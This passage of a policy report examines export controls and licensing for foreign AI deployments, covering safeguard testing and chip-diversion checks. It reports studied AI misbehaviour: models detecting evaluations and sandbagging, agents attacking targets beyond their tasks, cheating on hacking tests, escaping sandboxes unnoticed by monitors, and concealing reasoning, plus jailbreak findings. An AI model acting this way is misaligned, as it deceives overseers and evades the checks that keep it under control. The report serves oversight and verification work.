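This threshold is low for frontier training. At 8-bit precision, 12 million TPP equals 1.5 × 10^18 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations, the old 4E091 threshold, would take a little over two years at that rate, even if every chip ran at its theoretical maximum, which no real cluster achieves. The largest Chinese models took roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, according to Epoch AI estimates cited in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), and a run of that size would take at least five months. A company below the threshold can still train a smaller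 model or run an existing one for many users. The January 2025 rule would have allowed more through its exception for small orders of up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H200s.

BIS counts the computing power that restricted companies receive, not the size of the data center. It also adds together separate sites that are networked to share resources and workloads as a single whole. If a provider gave a Chinese customer 400 H200s in Malaysia and 400 in Indonesia, and the sites were networked this way, the total would be about 12.7 million TPP, which is over the threshold. A customer that rented 700 H200s from each of three unconnected providers appears to stay under it.

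It is less clear whether BIS would add together the computing power rented by two unrelated Chinese customers at one site. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests it would. Katten advises operators to track computing power by customer group, which suggests counting each group separately. If each customer rented 500 H200s, the data center would exceed the threshold only if the two were combined.

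A restricted company cannot avoid the rule by renting through an intermediary. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers both direct and indirect access, and Holland & Knight notes that BIS includes customers who train models for a restricted company or supply it with models. The rule would therefore cover a Singaporean developer that rents 2,000 H200s to build a model for a Chinese client, even though no Chinese company appears on the rental contract.

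BIS also claims that an older rule already covered part of this business. Since October 2023, exporters have needed a license for advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says that this has always included data centers where such a company buys the chips or uses more than half of the total computing power, and it advises violators to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions contestable. The more-than-half test and the new threshold of 12 million TPP cover different arrangements. A Chinese company using 600 of a data center's 1,000 H200s exceeds half the total but stays below the threshold, while one using 800 of 10,000 exceeds the threshold but uses only 8 percent of the total.

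The new requirement depends on what the supplier knows, which would normally give suppliers a reason to ask few questions. BIS therefore presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if the data center refuses to or cannot provide enough information about its customers and their owners, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule exempts computing power used only to rank or recommend products and content, as online shops and social networks do. Systems that generate new text or images do not qualify. Katten found that BIS's introduction to the rule is inconsistent with this exception, because it suggests that even operators who qualify will need a license after 90 days. The firm recommends confirming that the exception is available before relying on it.

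The data center rule has a stronger legal basis than the June letter because BIS attached the license to chips, which are clearly subject to the EAR. That basis is weaker for chips already installed. If a Malaysian data center starts renting existing servers to a large Chinese customer, BIS counts that as an in-country transfer, although only the service has changed and BIS's older advice left such services uncontrolled. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition such a license would lift.

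A license for computing power also does little to control the model that runs on it. The Philippine hospital group is not a restricted company, so the data center rule would not apply, and the group could run any model on the Malaysian servers, with or without safeguards. The rule also appears not to cover chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported them. A Chinese company that rented 5,000 H200s in Virginia would have far more computing power than it could rent in Johor without a license.

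### China's export catalogue

China's Commerce Ministry has used a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies to control exports since 2001. It added some algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the app's US business. On October 16, 2026, the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed 40 more entries. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

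ChinaTalk describes three alternative thresholds for large models:

- The developer used at least 10^26 operations to train the model.
- The model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, safety or volume of use.

The first threshold is the same number BIS chose for 4E091, and as of October 20 no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it. The second has more effect, since four Chinese models had passed it, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each answer, so a count of training operations makes these models look weaker than they are. A developer could still design its next model to stay just under 2 trillion parameters. The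 top-ten test is harder to avoid but harder to apply, because the draft names no ranking body and rankings often disagree. Reports also differ on whether these thresholds stand alone or apply only to models trained on "important data", the Chinese legal term for data whose leak could harm national security or the economy.

For a model above a threshold, China's proposed controls cover source code, architecture and training methods as well as weights, which is more than 4E091 covered. They do not cover hosted access, however. In July, Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best models, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October draft exempts use through an application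 programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's model. Use through websites and mobile apps is also exempt.

If the hospital group bought its model from a Chinese company instead, that company could serve the doctors remotely from Hangzhou without a license. Installing the same model in the Malaysian firm's data center would be an export and, above the thresholds, would need a license. If the Chinese company owned the data center, it might qualify for automatic licensing, which lets an export go ahead once the exporter registers it.

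The ministry justifies the controls on safety grounds. Its spokesperson warns in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that malicious groups could use AI that writes attack code to target critical infrastructure. That concern is real, but it doesn't explain why hosted access is exempt, since an attacker can also get code through an API. ChinaTalk describes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, which fits their scope better because a foreign competitor can learn far more from weights and training code than from a model's answers.

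Technology already in the public domain is exempt, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. According to ChinaTalk, since October 16 companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which China had never required while catalogue changes were still in draft. Registration covers licensing a technology abroad and selling it to a foreign owner. By October 22, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered the open release and overseas licensing of their models, according to a state media-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The public consultation ran until November 15.

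### Triggers and gaps compared

| Object | Rule | Trigger | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | US entry 4E091, January 2025 to November 2026, never enforced | Closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more | Hosted access, published weights, capable models trained with less computing |
| Hosted access | US letter to Anthropic, June 12 to 30, 2026 | Any foreign user of two named models | Disputed legal basis, all other models |
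| Chips | US entry 3A090 with license requirements by country | Chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more (1,600 if dense) going to a listed country | Remote use from another country, US-headquartered recipients in the five countries added in November 2026 |
| Data center computing power | US rule of November 19, 2026 | More than 12 million TPP provided to restricted companies, with linked sites counted together | Smaller rentals from unconnected providers, data centers inside the United States, safeguards on the model |
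| Model technology, including weights | Chinese catalogue entries proposed in October 2026 | 10^26 operations, 2 trillion parameters or a global top-ten ranking | Access through APIs, websites and apps, published technology |

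## Testing a foreign provider's safeguards before approval

Before licensing a deployment, officials have to find out whether the provider's safeguards work, but the provider has most of the evidence. In the hospital example, officials in Manila know only what the US company tells them about how its model behaved in testing, unless they can test the model themselves or find somebody they trust who has.

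### From published policies to assessors inside the company

Many leading developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they look for in their models and how they will respond. These frameworks are the easiest evidence to get, but also the weakest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of every rival would have scored 54 percent, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

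These grades measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. The loose wording is a bigger problem for a licensing officer. Most companies say they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, so a company that never takes those steps hasn't broken its commitment. A framework can show which dangers a company claims to test for and sometimes who makes the decisions. It is more useful where a law makes it binding. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation.

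Internal test reports contain actual results, but even a careful report establishes only how the company says its model performed. To judge the results, an officer needs the scoring method, a sample of the questions, and the exact version and settings of the model, all of which a provider may want to keep secret. Small choices in a test can change the score. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes the company's warning that results can shift when a question becomes multiple-choice or its answers change order. A model that refused every question about overdoses might do well on a safety test but be useless for writing discharge letters in an emergency department, so the officer should ask how often the model refuses harmless requests as well as how often it accepts harmful ones. Long conversations also need testing, because people often extract harmful information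 gradually.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by test results and other evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. For a license, it should address one stated use. The provider can argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. For the hospital deployment, the US company might argue that doctors can reach the model only through a form that accepts scans and patient notes, and that a radiologist checks every reading. An officer can examine each claim separately, which is impossible with a general assurance that the model is safe. But the officer needs access to the underlying evidence, because a convincing document can rest on weak tests.

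Anthropic's risk reports are close to safety cases, though they cover the company's models in general rather than one use. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published it with a review by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. For a later report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received an unredacted copy and, three weeks later, a revised version.

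METR was more critical in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

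A licensing officer with only the public version would have missed those examples. The reason for the low risk also matters, because an argument that depends on a model's limited abilities may fail for the next model even if the safeguards stay the same. METR's reviewers had only the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut passages from it, but did neither.

A government institute can check a provider's results itself, but it needs the model before release, preferably in two versions. Testers attack the safeguards on the version customers will get, and use a version without safeguards to see what a successful attacker would gain. The tests show how one model behaved under testing, but not how the company's staff respond to an alert.

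Outside assessors who work inside the company can discover problems that nobody put in a report, such as a monitoring team that ignores most of its alerts. To do this, they need staff accounts, internal documents and freedom to question employees. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

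In a separate project, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees, but redactions limited how it could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. Unlike bank examiners, who work for the regulator, METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation, and a foreign licensing authority would learn only what they publish or what Anthropic allows them to share.

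### Government testing in the United States and Britain

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on pre-release testing, asking developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq. The National Security Agency administers the program's classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents foreign governments from knowing what a passing model was tested on.

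The program is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Mondaq suggests that developers may find the testing close to compulsory in practice, since refusing could bring national security scrutiny. Taking part doesn't rule out such scrutiny, since Anthropic received the June 12 letter even though the government had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

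CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test their models before release. It concentrates on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests unreleased models, often with many of their restrictions removed. It cannot approve or ban them, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. A licensing authority that used AISI's results would still have to make its own decision.

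AISI also tests whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, stay within their instructions. It gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack targets outside the task. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people use. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra attacked outside targets substantially less often when AISI told it that anything not on a list was out of bounds. To apply a result like this to a deployment, an officer needs to know what instructions the customer's system will give the model.

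Scores for hacking ability need similar care. In another set of AISI tests, models had to find strings of text hidden in simulated systems. All five models broke the rules in some runs, for example by searching for solutions online. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. A model that looks up the answer may seem a better hacker than it is, so an officer could refuse a license over an ability the model lacks.

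None of these tests would show whether the hospital's model misreads chest scans. Philippine officials would have to check that themselves, but they could do it through an ordinary account, using scans of local patients whose diagnoses doctors have already confirmed.

### What a pass means in numbers

Suppose testers make 300 attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of the safeguards holding through 300 independent attempts would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 percent. A higher failure rate would make this result less likely. The testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent.

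If the safeguards never fail during testing, testers can approximate the upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. They need about 3,000 attempts without a failure to support a rate below 0.1 percent, and about 30,000 to support one below 0.01 percent. If the safeguards fail once, testers need 473 attempts, instead of about 300, to support a rate below 1 percent.

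A filter that misses 1 percent of attacks is inadequate if an attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 95 percent chance in 300. The filter is adequate only if the provider notices repeated attempts and closes the account, so the licensing officer should ask for tests of the filter and the account monitoring together.

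The calculation also applies only to attempts like those the testers made. If all 300 were in English, the result gives no bound for requests in Tagalog. A determined attacker will look for a method that nobody has tried. Amazon's researchers did this with Fable 5 after pre-launch testers had found no universal jailbreak.

How long a successful attack takes can be more informative than how many attacks failed. In earlier tests, the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. They still found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested. An officer who receives a "pass" should ask how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were and which methods they used.

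### A severity scale for jailbreaks

If skilled testers can nearly always find some weakness, a licensing authority needs a way to decide which weaknesses should stop an approval. On June 30, Anthropic proposed a scale for this purpose, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
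- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, since older and rival models could find the same flaws. It would also score low on breadth because it unlocked only one kind of behavior. If Commerce had agreed in advance to act only on jailbreaks that scored high on both, the Amazon report alone would not have justified the June order.

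The June proposal set no numerical threshold, so a licensing authority would have to choose one. It could, for example, score each of the four criteria from 0 to 3 and refuse approval while any unfixed jailbreak scored 3 for capability gain and at least 2 for breadth. Adding up the four scores would be a mistake, because a little-known technique that only experts could use would get a modest total even if it gave them a devastating ability, and foreign intelligence services employ such experts. Ease and discoverability matter more when the likely attackers are ordinary criminals.

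Scores will also change after approval. Capability gain falls when a rival releases a free model with the same abilities, and discoverability jumps when someone posts the technique online. The authority would need to decide who rescores a jailbreak and how quickly. Providers benefit from low scores, so a government institute would be better if it can get access to the model. The scale also covers only deliberate misuse, so the hospital's model could have no serious jailbreaks and still misread scans.

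### When a foreign provider refuses

A foreign authority usually needs the provider's consent for serious testing. It can buy an account and attack the product as any customer might, but an account won't give it an unreleased model or a version without safeguards, or show it how the provider monitors accounts. Its main leverage, if its own law allows, is to refuse approval. That threat is stronger when the approval covers a large market than when it covers a single hospital group.

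Even Britain, whose AISI is the best-funded government agency for regularly evaluating leading models, lost access to new models in September 2026, starting with Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. ITPro reports that Anthropic had never excluded AISI before. It also reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release at about the same time, so OpenAI was still cooperating. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that both companies would keep their new models from AISI.

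The Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models until US authorities judged them secure, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit. Anthropic did not tell AISI why it was withholding Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear whether the government's request caused that first refusal. If it did, AISI would have needed more than Anthropic's consent to test the model.

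The administration has reversed its position, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test models before release. Narayan had lobbied for the change and partly credited a summit with King Charles III that brought ministers and technology executives together. He would not promise that access would last, saying that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." The Philippines has no comparable institute to offer as a testing partner and would probably find it harder to win such a reversal.

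One remedy is joint testing, in which a smaller country takes part in tests that a larger one runs. Philippine officials could supply questions in Tagalog and send a specialist, while AISI or CAISI provided equipment and access. AISI agreed in May 2026 to share evaluation practices and research findings with Australia's institute, and a joint statement with Germany followed in June. Sharing a model is harder than sharing methods, however, because an agreement between two governments does not oblige a developer to give the second one access.

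A country could instead recognize another government's results. This costs the importing country little and spares the provider repeated tests. But the importing country needs the full results, and they must cover the dangers it cares about and the version and safeguards its hospitals will use. The provider also has to prove that it is supplying the model the testers examined. Much of this information may be unavailable. For instance, the public learned of CAISI's favorable opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic. Philippine officials might also worry that US officials would be lenient with a US exporter. And recognition works only if someone has shared results, so a country that relied on AISI would have had none to use when Mythos 5.1 came out.

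*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions. An international organization would check whether a country's AI rules and enforcement met minimum standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits countries' oversight of air safety. Participating countries would ban imports of goods that contain, or were made using, AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export AI chips to those jurisdictions. If the United States were certified, the Philippine government could rely on US regulators without seeing the model, and US companies would not have to admit foreign inspectors.

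This certification would help small countries most, but it would work only if importers were willing to boycott uncertified exporters. Few countries could realistically boycott the United States or China, because much of the world's advanced AI comes from them. If the standard included compulsory testing, the United States might fail it, because the June 2 order keeps testing voluntary. A certificate would also cover the general quality of a country's regulation, so officials in Manila would still know little about the filters on one hospital's model.

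For the hospital deployment, recognizing a good foreign test seems the most practical option for dangers such as hacking, where Philippine officials would have little to add. They could then spend their time on scans and discharge letters. Joint testing is worth the extra work where local conditions change the danger, for example if safeguards are weaker in Tagalog. Certification needs an international organization that does not yet exist.

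### Models that suspect a test

All of these remedies depend on test results, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic found that its models did this in some scenarios, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also warned that models could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of dangerous abilities. An officer who saw only the scores might approve a model whose safeguards are too weak.

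AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) describes similar problems in its tests of unreleased models. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

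The 1 percent bound depends on the model behaving in tests as it would for a customer. A model that considers that it might be in a test may still do so, but testers can't assume it. If the model suspected a test in all 300 attempts, the clean result supports a claim only about how it behaves when it suspects a test.

Testers often read a model's written reasoning to learn why it behaved as it did, but this is becoming less reliable. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra can solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. Such a model may be able to detect that it is being tested without showing this in its written reasoning.

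AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 percent of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of the total. AISI used a version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. These figures give an officer good reason to ask for monitoring results from the model in the application and to reject results from an older one, although they can't predict how often a hospital's model would misbehave.

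More realistic tests partly address this problem. Anthropic now bases some of its tests on real internal transcripts, but acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in July in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside an AISI test. When they recreated the test in simulation, the model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. They recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation.

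An officer who follows this advice would count every failure in full and give less weight to clean results from runs where the model's output mentioned a test. For the hospital deployment, Manila could also run a trial where doctors submit old patient files, with the names removed, through their ordinary accounts and among their normal requests. Little would then mark the files as a test, and the doctors could compare the model's readings with diagnoses they already know.

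## Checking the data center, the customer and the use

An officer who is satisfied with the model still has to check that the Malaysian data center exists, that it holds the chips named in the application, and that the hospital group is real and will use the system for scans and letters. Before approval, the officer can study the paperwork, the customer's owners and the building. Other checks have to wait until the hardware arrives, and someone has to repeat them, because chips can move and customers can change.

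Chips appear to go missing in large numbers. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* puts the total alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025 at the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is estimated to have imported legally or made itself. Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations. In late 2026, Bloomberg reported finding servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center. Their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed shipping them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

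*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check exported chips that BIS could adopt within about a year. BIS could run the checks itself, require exporters to run them, or accredit private auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald rate a method's effectiveness as high if state-linked buyers, firms hiding behind shell companies and professional smugglers would all find it hard to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated opponent could evade it, and a low rating means a moderately resourced opponent could do so alone.

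| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export document checks | Location | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspections | Location | High | Invasive |
| Remote video inspections | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Auditor-directed video walkthroughs | Location | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return requests | Location | High | Relatively invasive |
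| Location by signal delay | Location | High | Not invasive |
| Enhanced KYC checks | Customer | Medium | Not invasive |
| KYC compliance audits | Customer | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business cross-checks | Use | Low | Not invasive |
| Audits of computing power sold | Use | Medium | Relatively invasive |

The researchers based these ratings on their own judgment, not on trials. They also weighed costs by judgment, and give dollar figures only for checking location by signal delay. Only methods that check location are rated high, so a licensing officer can expect better evidence about where the chips are than about who uses them or for what.

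### Documents and site visits

Tracing documents is the cheapest check. Suppose the Malaysian firm has a license for 1,000 H200 chips in 125 servers. An auditor picks some of the chips at random and compares the license, purchase order, invoice and end-user statement to see whether the parties, quantities and destination match. The auditor then compares these documents with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving report. If the invoice lists 125 servers and the warehouse received 110, somebody has to account for the other 15.

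Documents can be forged, and chips get harder to trace with each resale. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller intends to divert the goods. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are most useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

The same file can help the officer check before approval whether the data center has enough power for the servers. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 125 of them need roughly 1,250 kilowatts, plus power for cooling. If the Malaysian firm's lease provides only 300 kilowatts, the officer should ask where most of the servers are going.

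Before an on-site inspection, the operator sends the inspector an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will be present. The inspector counts the servers, checks the serial numbers of a random sample, takes photographs stamped with time and place, and reports any discrepancies. This works best with an independent list of what should be there. BIS's export records show what companies have shipped over the years, which may differ from what is in the building today. BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, but BIS does require them from Data Center Validated End Users, which are operators that it has approved in advance and that report twice a year.

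The number of chips to check is calculated the same way as the number of attacks in a safeguards test. If somebody has diverted 5 percent of a large stock, a random sample of 59 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, because the chance that all 59 are in place is 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent. If they have diverted only 1 percent, the inspector needs to check 299 chips for the same chance of finding one missing.

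These sample sizes hardly change as the stock grows, so random checks are a light burden on an operator with 100,000 chips but a heavy one on a small site. If 10 of the Malaysian firm's 1,000 chips were missing, an inspector would need to check 258 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

The inspector also has to draw the sample from the export records, because a sample drawn from the racks can't include a chip that has left. And the calculation assumes that the inspector recognizes any replica left in a chip's place. If half of all replicas pass as genuine, a 5 percent diversion is as hard to find as a 2.5 percent one, and the sample has to double to 119.

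Regular visits need not cost much compared with the chips. Grunewald, in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if inspectors visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005 percent of the chips' purchase price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which seems realistic only if the auditors have staff in the region. BIS has a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia, so most of the inspectors would have to come from private firms.

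### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). The case concerns a company in Southeast Asia that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly posed as the end user, had the servers repackaged in unmarked boxes, and sent many of them on to China. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of servers were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

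The manufacturer was Super Micro Computer, according to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026). One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founded the company and sat on its board. Another managed its Taiwan office, and the third, Ting-Wei Sun, was an outside broker. The company said that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it was cooperating with investigators.

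Super Micro's compliance team checked where the servers had gone. Prosecutors allege that the defendants prepared for this by placing thousands of non-working replicas of the servers where the buyer was supposedly storing its purchases. Some were set up in a rented warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The warehouse's surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker later relabeling some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

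The indictment also describes a compliance auditor who was enjoying entertainment that the buyer had paid for instead of inspecting the warehouse. Sun sent the auditor photographs and videos of the replicas. During an inspection, one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, that Sun has since pleaded guilty and Liaw denies the charges. The third man was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The account of the replicas remains an allegation against Liaw, but it is detailed enough for inspectors to learn from.

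A matching serial number on a sticker is weak evidence that a server is genuine. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for signs of tampering with labels, test whether the equipment works, and check the credentials of everyone present against names submitted in advance. They suggest using serial numbers for a first screening and then asking for attestation from a powered-on chip, which a replica cannot provide. In a warehouse, the inspector would have to choose some boxes and have the servers inside plugged in. This takes time and electricity, but it would have exposed a room full of replicas at the first attempt.

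The case also raises the question of who should inspect. If the allegations are true, executives with an interest in the sale were working against their own company's compliance team, and the buyer was entertaining the auditor. Private export auditors might not be much more independent, since importers would hire them under Grunewald's proposal. BIS would accredit the auditors, approve their plans and penalize any that didn't follow them. It would be safer still if BIS also chose the auditor for each site and repeated a few inspections itself.

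### Cameras and return requests

Inspectors can use video instead of visiting in person. In one version, an operator installs fixed cameras that film one another, so that any tampering is recorded. Each camera has a cryptographic certificate that identifies it and marks its footage with the time and place. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses sealed cameras in a similar way to watch nuclear material, but its models are not for sale. The best commercial substitute that Avellar and Grunewald found has certificates but may not record location.

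In the other version, an employee walks through the building with a camera while the auditor gives directions. AI can now generate a convincing live video of a room that does not exist, so the auditor might make unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code, to make a fake harder to prepare. Both versions get a medium rating. They are better suited to routine follow-up at a site that somebody has already visited than to a first inspection.

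Even perfect surveillance covers only the sites inspectors know about. A camera in the Malaysian data center would miss any servers the firm kept elsewhere. The IAEA relied heavily on inspecting individual facilities in its early decades, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program. It later began to consider everything it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities.

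Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending an inspector to the site. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The short deadline would make it difficult to bring a chip back from another country in time. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

BIS would need a register of who owns each chip. ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* proposes that sellers record every sale under an ID assigned during manufacturing and report resales and losses. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica or a chip marked with another chip's number.

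Avellar and Grunewald expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centers already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year. But to have a 95 percent chance of detecting that 10 chips were missing, BIS would have to call in 258 of the Malaysian firm's 1,000, more than 50 times its normal yearly replacements. Return requests make more sense across a whole country's stock, where any one site would have to send back only a few chips at a time.

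### Location by signal delay

Timing a message to a chip and back can also help establish the chip's location. This is the main alternative to GPS, which is a poor choice because its signals are easy to fake and often do not reach inside data centers, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the answer took.

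Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 km per millisecond. If the chip's answer comes back after 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 km, so the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server. It may be much closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. Each landmark server gives a circle that must contain the chip, so the chip lies where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as one of the main technical difficulties.

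For the Malaysian data center, even one landmark server in Kuala Lumpur would be useful. A reply within 10 milliseconds would place a chip within 1,000 km of the server, ruling out every Chinese province, since the nearest, Hainan, is more than 1,800 km away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,700 km away, would need at least 37 milliseconds to reply. But the 1,000 km radius also covers Singapore and parts of Indonesia and Thailand. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts the method's precision at between about 10 and 1,000 km. The method can show that a chip is not in China, but it would probably not reveal that the Malaysian firm had moved a server across town to another customer, even though such a move can need its own license.

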